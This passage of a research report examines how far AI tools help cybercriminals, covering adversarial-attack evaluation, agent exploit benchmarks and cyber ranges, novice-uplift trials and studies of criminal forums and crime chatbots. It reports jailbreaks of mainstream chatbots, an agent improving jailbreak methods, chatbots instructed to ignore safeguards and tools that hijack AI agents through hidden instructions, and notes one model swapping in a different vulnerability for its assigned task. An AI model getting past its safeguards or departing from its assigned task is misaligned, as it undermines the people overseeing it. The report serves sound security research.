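Users of attack libraries still had to choose settings such as the step size. A badly chosen step size can make an attack fail against a weak defence, which makes the defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020) aimed to remove these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their version of projected gradient descent starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

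Croce and Hein also replaced the usual loss with one that is unaffected by scaling the model's raw scores. With the usual loss, one published model was so confident in its answers that the gradient rounded to zero in the computer's arithmetic, and the standard attack could not use it to find changes to the input. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack work far better.

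AutoAttack combines two versions of this method with two existing attacks, one of which needs only the model's outputs. The user has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and measured how often each model still gave the right answer under attack. In all but two cases, the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and a version that used slightly more computation left only one exception. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower.

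AutoAttack showed that the original tests had overstated how well the defences worked, in some cases by a lot. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, and it became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 models by then. That paper also automated the choice of which attacks to combine.

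### AI systems that devise the attack

AutoAttack still requires someone to get the defended model running in a form it can attack. This can take hours with research code, and an unusual defence may need a custom attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work.

The researchers first searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code. Most of the code they tried would not run even after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which teachers had rewritten to be easy to analyse. An AI agent received the code and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images within a fixed limit. The agent beat a defence if it reduced the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

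Coding agents built for other benchmarks beat none of the defences. The researchers then wrote a harness that split the job into four stages: running the model, making its gradient usable, trying a single-step attack, and extending that attack to many steps. The first results came out in March 2025, and Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported better ones in July.

| System | Course exercises beaten | Published defences beaten |
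|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Tests that use tidy exercises can be a poor guide to how well a model attacks published defences, as the gap between the columns shows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well as Opus 4 on the course material but beat fewer than half as many published defences.

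Most of the failures were programming failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed against 40 of the 51 published defences, and in half of those it never got past the first step. Only two failures came at the last step, where the agent had to extend a working single-step attack. In the March tests, no model beat any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning package. The agents kept calling functions that the old version did not have.

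Some of the defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. That probably did not inflate the March scores much, because giving the agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped. The agents' access to the complete code of every defence is a more important limit on what the scores show about criminal use. The models tested were released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. Current models would very likely do better, because the main obstacle was awkward code and AI systems have since become much better at programming.

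In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an AI agent improve existing programs for defeating chatbot safeguards until they clearly outperformed every earlier method. This suggests that even designing new attack methods takes less human skill than before.

### Malware detectors

Fooling a malware detector, unlike fooling an image classifier, can directly help with an intrusion. It is also harder, because a program may no longer run if its bytes are altered, while a photograph can still be viewed after its pixels are changed. The attacker can therefore use only changes that leave the program's behaviour intact.

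*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) presents secml-malware, a research tool that automatically makes such changes to Windows programs. Some detectors analyze a list of features chosen by experts rather than the program itself. Gradients can still guide an attack on these detectors if the attacker can build a real program with the altered features. The study concludes that these attacks can run automatically and produce altered inputs on a large scale.

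Biggio and colleagues describe a similar restriction for PDF files. Removing content from a malicious file isn't feasible, and adding content may change several of the features that a detector measures.

### Why no criminal kit followed

The toolboxes are free and, like Blackhole, offer ready-made attacks that somebody else maintains. But criminals usually have easier ways to get past a detector. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore given low priority to defences against the laboratory attacks.

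In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no case that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small part of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

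Real systems are also harder to query than laboratory models. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from repeated queries. The response also comes after a delay, so a spammer may not be able to tell which message triggered it.

Human expertise can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the solution with fewer queries may well have taken longer. Academic work rarely counts the time or money an attack takes. Of 88 papers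 on attacks on models at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system.

The exploit-kit trade supports the argument about cost. Its sellers already had quick and fairly cheap ways to evade antivirus programs, so a tool that computes gradients would have had to be cheaper or work better.

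The evidence on what attackers do is weaker. The phishing pages that experts examined were ones the detector had classified with low confidence, but Biggio and colleagues had pointed out that a sensible attacker aims for a high-confidence error. A page that achieved this would have passed as legitimate and never reached the experts. Incident databases are also incomplete, because a victim who finds malware that evaded detection can seldom tell how its author altered it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients.

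Attackers can also automate their search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they might try random changes, keep the best and repeat. Gradients mainly save effort by showing which changes matter most.

Reports from 2026 have not overturned the argument, but they add little independent support. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a system that detects intrusions in network traffic, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this instead of a new search. In June 2026 Emily Jia of the security company ReliaQuest, drawing on incident response and research on criminal forums, reported that attackers mostly add AI to their existing methods to save time and make the results, such as phishing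 pages, more convincing. This fits the idea that criminals stick with what works, but it does not test whether anyone attacks detection models.

The cost argument is probably weaker now than it was in 2022. In the March 2025 tests, an agent's attempt to break a defence cost about $0.50 to $4. The basic methods also take little expertise. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a study meant to be accessible to students, uses both the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent on image and text models. Access to the target has not become easier in the same way, since an agent still needs the detector's code or a detector that will answer its queries. Antivirus products are easier to obtain than a company's internal spam filter, so if criminals start to sell a kit for attacking models, it will most likely be for malware detectors.

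## Tests of AI agents and of novices who use them

Well before language models existed, computers could write some exploits automatically by analysing a program's logic. Like later AI agents, these early systems relied on some help from the people who set the test, and the amount of help matters a great deal when interpreting their scores.

### Earlier systems, 2008 to 2024

A patch fixes a vulnerability but also reveals its location to anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program. David Brumley and colleagues automated this comparison in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008). Their system looked for a check the patch had added, such as a limit on the length of a file name. It then turned the program's steps into logical constraints and solved them for an input that would fail the new check. An unpatched copy would accept that input and misbehave. The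 system produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, but not all of the exploits gave an attacker control of the machine.

In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines had to find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities without human help. The programs they attacked ran on a simplified operating system written for the contest. The winner, Mayhem, came from a company Brumley had co-founded. Mayhem then competed against human teams and finished last.

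In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues tested an agent built on the language model GPT-4 on a small set of publicly known vulnerabilities. The agent exploited 87% of them when it had their public descriptions, but almost none without the descriptions. The open-weight models in the same study exploited none.

All three results are now out of date. GPT-4 depended on a description of the vulnerability, which was the main reason for thinking that agents would only repeat what people had already found. Agents no longer depend on such descriptions.

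### Writing exploits

Since 2024 researchers have mostly measured agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. In CyberGym, an agent gets the code of a whole software project and a description of a known vulnerability. It has to find the flaw and build an input that triggers it, which is the first part of writing an exploit. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can successfully attack web applications with known vulnerabilities.

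In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues gave the best scores on these two benchmarks as 28.9% and 12.5%. Both figures were soon out of date. *Section 3*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 83% on CyberGym and that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 51%. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and risks.) By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had dropped CVE-Bench as saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

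Anthropic had the same problem when it released Mythos Preview, because no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model. Two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared within about a month. The table gives results on the current tests. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity, which roughly means that it can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems and write exploits for them without a person guiding each step. The last two rows come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in attacks and that worked with OpenAI on this evaluation.

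| Test | Task | What the agent receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities | The project's code and a description of the flaw | Mythos Preview: 83% |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | The code, a description, the patch and debugging tools | GPT-6 Astra: 100% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 programs of kinds that OpenAI uses internally; all but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days | The source code | GPT-6 Astra: 10 of 22; GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor: 1 |
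| FrontierCyber | Reach 226 goals on current software and devices | The product and a goal, with no planted flaw | GPT-6 Astra: 86; GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out 10 attacks with many stages | A scenario and a goal | GPT-6 Astra: 59% on average; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% |

ExploitBench is in effect a harder version of Brumley's task, since the agent again starts from the patch. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score probably overstates its ability, because OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, the model could not exploit the vulnerability it had been assigned, so it used a different one that it recalled from the same software.

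OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test using only vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. GPT-6 Astra still took full control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It also used two zero-days that nobody had told it about, which it could not have memorized.

FrontierCyber is closer to what a real attacker faces. The largest gain was on the challenges Irregular had labelled Easy, where the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges (39%) than on the Medium ones (30%), which suggests that people are not very good at predicting which challenges will be difficult for an agent. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. Irregular reports no dollar figures but estimates that each success cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as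 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. OpenAI's own experts, however, got working exploits from GPT-6 Astra for two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave the model the source code, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. The model finished the operating system exploit within 12 hours. The browser exploit took 29 hours, plus another 12 because the first version worked only on a copy that lacked some of the usual protections.

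The two findings may differ only because OpenAI allowed so much time and so many agents. Both sources have an interest in the results, though OpenAI has little obvious reason to exaggerate a danger that obliged it to add safeguards before release. In the browser test, experts noticed that the first exploit had worked on an unrealistic target. A novice might well have stopped after 29 hours with an exploit that failed on real victims.

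Claude Mythos 5.2 is also at the level of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released it in November and reports that it is better than earlier versions at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Attacking a simulated network

An exploit usually gets the attacker into one machine. To test how AI agents handle the next steps, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with machines, accounts and vulnerabilities.

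The best-known test is called The Last Ones. The agent starts with access to a company's network and must steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, including finding other machines, stealing passwords and working out what unfamiliar programs do. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has a simple harness, a standard collection of security-testing tools and up to 100 million tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge for them.

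In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These were small networks with weak defences, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Models took many months to master The Last Ones but solved Zero Energy within one generation. Zero Energy is the stronger result because AISI had not intended some of the ways in.

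AISI also tracks progress with a "time horizon". It gives a model many separate security tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. The time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied.

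It is hard to say how much better, because only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. These limits make any exact doubling time for 2026 uncertain, but they don't change the conclusion that progress has been fast.

In spring, some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do. One of their points, recorded in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), was that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it gives little reason to doubt the capability itself, which a second company had reached within weeks.

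### What anyone can run

Nearly all the results above come from closed models, which people can use only through the developer. AISI tested the closed models on Zero Energy with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The public gets more restricted versions. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model in two forms. According to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

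No one vets the users of an open-weight model, and people who run one can often remove its refusal training. The best open-weight model is therefore a better guide to what an unvetted user can do.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, but was closer to seven months behind on The Last Ones, a longer test. AISI could not tell whether it stalled there because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long task.

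That same month, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026). On ExploitBench, the best closed models of the time took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and it finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network.

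That single success matters more to an attacker than the average does, because an attacker with many targets can fail nine times and still get into the tenth. But it came on a range with a planted route. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had no verified successes on the firm's FrontierCyber benchmark, which has nothing planted. Kimi K3 was noticeably better than GLM-5.2 at keeping track of a long attack and recovering from setbacks, but it could not yet turn its research on real products into a working result.

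Its successor is much closer. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. The delay between the release of Mythos 5 and that of Kimi's weights was thus about five months, within the July estimate. If the delay stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and one large jump in either open-weight or closed models would make it wrong.

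Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI calculated that a full run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. These figures can replace the invented $2 per target in the earlier profit formula. If a successful attack on a small shop is worth $1,000, an attacker who pays $46 per attempt must succeed more than 4.6% of the time to make a profit. At $1.19 per attempt, about one success in 840 is enough to break even. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed much worse than GLM-5.2 on the range, so its attempts are also less likely to succeed. Attacking a real shop's network might take far fewer tokens than a 32-step exercise, or the network might have defenses that the exercise lacks.

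### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones and the other early ranges have no one defending them and no security software that reacts to an intruder. An agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm, whereas in a real company an alarm might lead someone to disconnect the machine.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacking fixed, undefended ranges succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. When AI agents defended the same kind of network, the attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time. However, the defenders were as advanced as the attackers. A small company is unlikely to have anything like them, so the undefended results may be more realistic for it.

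Irregular's results on single skills are consistent with this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both the exploit tasks and the simulated network attacks. It scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently become much better at breaking in while barely improving at staying hidden. AISI has not yet shown how the best models it has tested perform against people trying to stop them, though Zero Energy's stronger controls narrow this gap in the evidence.

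The ranges also begin after the first two stages of an intrusion, choosing the victim and gaining entry. FrontierCyber and the exploit benchmarks cover part of the second stage, but their designers still choose the product and set the goal. Choosing a good victim is hard, as Herley's work on targeted attackers showed, and no benchmark here scores an agent on whether the victim was worth the effort.

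A range is also built to be attacked, so an agent can safely assume that there is something to find, even though it doesn't know the layout. On a real network, it may use up its whole budget on a company with no usable weakness, or damage an old, undocumented machine and alert the staff. Zero Energy is again the most realistic range, because its designers did not build in a path for attackers.

Every test ends when the agent reaches the data or the flag, a hidden piece of text that proves it got in. A criminal still has to make money from that access. If the need for money mules and negotiators limits a criminal's income, a better score on The Last Ones will raise that income only a little.

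The tests can also make agents look weaker than they are. AISI used a simple harness and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. A criminal group can build a better harness, as the developers of ARTEX and similar frameworks have tried to do, and can keep an agent running for as long as the group expects to profit.

### Do the tools help novices?

All these scores measure what an agent does alone, so they do not directly show what a beginner achieves with one, which is the question raised by Schneier's distinction between skill and ability. AISI labels its easiest tasks "technical non-expert", meaning that such a person could normally solve them, but no non-experts take part in the tests.

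Measuring how much a tool helps novices requires a controlled trial that compares people's performance on similar tasks with and without it. Such trials seem to be rare for security tasks. The best known is in *CyberSecEval 3*, which Meta published in 2024. Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half not. They first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet to help, then another of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest language model at the time. Neither the novices nor the experts got significantly further with the model than without it.

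That result is weak evidence about 2026 because the participants had a chatbot rather than an agent. The trial also had no separate control group. Each participant worked first without AI and then with it, so practice or tiredness could have affected the second stage. With only 31 people at each level of experience, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The newer evidence on beginners who use agents is much more limited. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agentic framework called CAI on tasks from a national security contest. The framework let the student try many strategies and spend little time on each. Schachner also raises problems of trust and dependency, since a beginner has trouble judging whether the agent's work is sound. With only one student and no comparison group,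 this case study cannot show how much the framework helped.

Nobody has yet shown in a good trial whether novices or experts gain more from current agents. Part of the difficulty is the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term because it does not specify how a study was done, what quantity it estimated or in which direction the effect went. Suppose an agent raises novices' success rate from 2% to 20%, and experts' from 40% to 75%. Novices' rate has risen tenfold while experts' has less than doubled, but experts gained 35 percentage points and novices gained 18. Which group had the larger uplift depends on the measure, so researchers have to choose one before the trial begins.

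The most useful measures of the threat from non-experts are probably the novices' final success rate and the number of people who could reach it. If there are a hundred times as many novices as experts, a rise in the novices' success rate from 2% to 20% matters a lot, even though experts still succeed far more often.

A decisive trial would randomly assign both novices and experts to work with or without an agent. The control group would still have the internet and ordinary attack tools, because real beginners already have them. Some participants would get a public model with its safeguards on, and others an open-weight model. Otherwise it would be hard to separate what the technology can do from what a beginner can get it to do.

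The task should start outside an unfamiliar network with a live defender, and the researchers should record how far each person gets, how long it takes, what it costs and whether the defender notices. To test how participants choose a target, the researchers could offer several simulated companies of differing value. Collecting money is harder to simulate ethically, but they could at least ask participants to identify which stolen files a victim would pay for.

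Such a trial would also need more people than Meta's. By the usual formula, it takes about 75 people with the tool and 75 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 20%. Comparing the novices' gain with the experts' takes considerably more people, because the uncertainties in the two gains add up.

The trial could easily add a group in which agents run without a person, and this group might be the most informative. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra needed no help once it had started, so a novice who only launched it would presumably have done as well as an expert who did the same. If novices with an agent score about the same as the agent alone, they are contributing nothing, and the agent does as well without their help. If they score lower, they are getting in its way, perhaps by stopping too early or trusting a false success. If experts score well above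 the agent alone, skill still helps, and the trial's records should show at which stage.

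## What studies of criminal forums find

Nobody has run such a trial, but people on criminal forums have been trying AI tools since 2022 and posting about the results. Their posts are some of the best evidence on how much the tools help non-experts outside a laboratory. The main study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), found that beginners had gained little by mid-2026. People who could already program and people who ran bots and scams had gained more.

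### How the researchers chose and read the posts

Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels held by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre. They looked for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", and kept discussions that began in or after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "model" and "prompt".

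Two researchers read 3,203 of these threads. They drew 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a program had found in the collection. A language model selected the other 2,603 as being about AI coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About a fifth of the threads the language model picked were irrelevant. The rest gave a misleading picture because they were mostly long debates about AI coding. The random samples contained more common uses that the model had missed, so the 600 threads chosen without it matter more than you would expect from their number.

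A revised version of the study adds posts up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. That is about 80% more than seven months earlier, although changes in what the collection covers may explain part of the increase. The researchers read only 575 threads for the update, so its findings are less certain.

### Two ways AI might change cybercrime

According to innovation theory, a new technology rarely spreads just because it is available. People try it in small niches and adapt it to their own work. Most attempts fail, and others copy the few that succeed. Hughes and colleagues treat cybercrime as a collection of small start-ups in an unusually harsh market, with no outside investors, little reliable information and a constant risk of arrest.

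Research on criminal forums has used a model from Ross Anderson and colleagues that describes how a criminal use of technology grows. Once the right conditions exist, criminals have to overcome barriers to entry, such as a lack of skill, and find a way to expand. Bottlenecks and active defenders can still hold them back, and eventually competition for victims or resources limits growth. AI coding tools mainly lower the skill barrier, so they would do little for a criminal business whose bottleneck is moving stolen money.

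The researchers then describe two possible futures, intended as upper and lower bounds rather than forecasts. In the "stand-alone complex", named after a science-fiction anime series, AI agents perform most of a criminal gang's functions, and sellers package them so that one person can run the whole operation. This would change the trade as much as cybercrime-as-a-service did. People would still have work to do because the tools would be unreliable and rival operators would fight over hacked machines and hosting.

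In the modest scenario, called "vibercrime", chatbots save skilled criminals some time and let more beginners in, but the business models and the structure of the market stay the same. The beginners flood the market with poor products built on code they do not understand. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking an AI system for a program in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code.

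### Who gained from the tools

Beginners mostly found ready-made scripts more useful than AI coding tools. Someone has usually tested a script that circulates on a forum, but a chatbot's code may contain errors that a beginner cannot spot or describe. Experienced members often mocked people who posted AI-written attack code. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. So for beginners, AI had not achieved even what the vibercrime scenario assumes. Their preference for ready-made scripts also fits the work-averse attacker described earlier.

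Skilled programmers used AI to save time on routine jobs such as looking up error messages and writing short scripts, often for legitimate work or hobbies. Some worried that relying on it was making them worse at programming.

The clearest gains went to people who ran bots, spam websites and romance scams. These schemes earn little per attempt and were already heavily automated, so cheap text and pictures help. Forum members used chatbots to fill websites that earn money from advertising, and used cloned voices to win victims' trust. They still did much of the work by hand, and many schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week.

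AI also reduced their income. Website operators complained that Google's AI summaries had cut their traffic, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. In terms of the profit formula, AI lowered both the cost and the value of an attempt.

From January 2026, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers were doing. They used it mainly to write the ordinary software that any online business needs, and newcomers complained that they could get nothing useful out of it without expertise. Many members announced a finished program and then complained that they could not make money from it. They used agents mostly for dull administrative work and running bots. Hughes and colleagues conclude that up to mid-2026 there was no evidence that AI had caused major disruption to the "hacking" side of cybercrime.

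### Two other forum studies

CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone, so the most skilled criminals may be elsewhere. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) partly fills this gap, because its sample includes forums that vet new members or admit them only by invitation. The study covers 163 threads from 21 forums, dating from January to July 2025. Members were still experimenting with AI, and they saw more promise in using it for scams than for malware. One elite forum, Exploit, opened an AI section in March 2025 at members' request. Dupont and colleagues concluded that only a small core of innovators had real expertise in using AI for crime. Their data end before the surge in AI coding in early 2026.

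In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched for AI terms in about 373,000 posts and comments made up to January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum. Only 0.3% contained one. Of these, 62% were in the hacking community, while the bank fraud and money laundering communities together had eight. This suggests that criminals hardly used AI when collecting their money, although the search misses anyone who uses a chatbot without mentioning it.

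The result seems to contradict the finding that scammers gained most. The most likely explanation is that the Dread communities deal mainly with stolen cards, forged documents and bank accounts, not with bots and romance scams. Also, the people who like to discuss new tools may not be the ones who earn money from them.

### Why beginners still go to forums

Hughes and colleagues report that newcomers value a forum's company and sense of belonging as much as its technical knowledge. A chatbot can explain a technique but cannot give a beginner a reputation among other hackers. Several forums tried to revive interest by adding AI features, including their own chatbots, but many members objected that they came to talk to people. They also resented others who posted AI-written text to build a reputation.

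These social ties probably slow the spread of chatbots as teachers. But the evidence comes from people who chose to join a forum. Someone content to learn alone from a chatbot would have no reason to post there, so they would not appear in the study's data.

### Whether safeguards made a difference

Forum members at first found it easy to jailbreak mainstream chatbots, or get around their safeguards. After late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many turned to open-weight models on their own computers. Jailbreaks for these models keep working because the safeguards never change, but the models were slower and much less capable than mainstream chatbots.

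Hughes and colleagues conclude that even safeguards people can get around add enough difficulty and delay to hinder crime on a large scale. They also cite a 2023 advert offering fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. The existence of such services suggests that most customers could not easily make the pictures themselves, and the researchers propose tracking the price to measure how well safeguards work.

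The complaints are good evidence that safeguards hindered people, but they do not show how many gave up. Part of the argument is also out of date, because it relied on open-weight models being poor substitutes, and by July 2026 the best of them were only months behind frontier models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that month that restricted access and high costs were beginning to matter less to criminals.

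### Chatbots sold for crime

Since 2023, sellers have also offered chatbots that they say were built for crime. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) identified 14 such services in 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, and another 198, free to use, on two public sites where anyone can set up a chatbot. Most of those whose workings the researchers could establish used existing models, either commercial ones instructed to ignore their safeguards or open-weight ones without safeguards.

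Some of the products worked, and the best wrote malicious code that ran and evaded antivirus scanners. Others were apparently scams. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. By March 2024, only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the models behind them.

WormGPT still made money for its seller. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, that its cryptocurrency addresses received in less than two months of 2023. AhnLab's *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools* describes a later leak of records on more than 19,000 WormGPT users. The original seller had announced the service's closure after press attention, so these users may be customers of a successor with the same name.

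Forum members were interested in criminal AI products but rarely satisfied with them. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and almost no reports of success. People who said they had developed one much-publicised service admitted that anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Dupont and colleagues read threads that named 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced members dismissed several as scams, and some feared sellers would steal from customers.

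The Blackhole exploit kit had a control panel that showed customers how many computers they had infected. Beginners who buy a chatbot have no similar way to check their results, which may be why poor products keep selling.

### Attack tools advertised in 2026

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (August 2026) describes more ambitious products. One is APEX AI, whose seller claims it can produce a complete plan for a ransomware attack from a company's web domain, with the commands for each step. Jambul Tologonov, a researcher at Trellix, told Cybersecurity Dive that someone who "wouldn't know where to begin" could now get a plan as good as an elite hacker's.

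A more modest advert for an apparently related $100-a-month service, also called APEX-AI, warns that serious work takes skill with AI and that the product is "a tool, not a wizard". Sellers seldom play down what they sell, so this is fairly good evidence that a beginner can't do serious work just by pressing a button.

What sellers promise, what works and what people use are often quite different:

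| Product | What the seller promises | Evidence that it works | Evidence that people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | Malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites | Lin and colleagues paid and got nothing | 84 payments, which show purchases only |
| APEX AI (2026) | A full attack plan for any target | A sample plan and a demonstration exploit, both from sellers | Interest from buyers within a day |
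| MessiahGPT (2026) | A model trained without any ethical limits, from $8 a month | Trellix found it online but could not verify the technical claims | Cybersecurity Dive reports that some hackers used it |
| Mainstream chatbots and coding tools | General help, with safeguards | Skilled forum members report saving time | Widespread use for coding from January 2026 |

Trellix says the tools it describes are in active use, but most of its evidence is adverts, prices and buyers' comments. The demonstration exploit targeted a WinRAR vulnerability that had been public since 2025, so it does not show that the tool can find new vulnerabilities. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that criminals were charging $150 a month for tools that hide instructions in emails and documents to hijack a victim's AI agent. The security company Proofpoint had not yet linked any specific attack to these tools.

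The trade in stolen accounts is better evidence of what criminals want. Trellix found a trader who bought access to other people's Claude accounts in bulk, paying between $0.50 and $35 for each, depending on the subscription and how much of its allowance was left. This trade makes sense only if customers want the mainstream product. That is consistent with Hughes et al. and Dupont et al., who found that forum members mostly use ordinary AI models.

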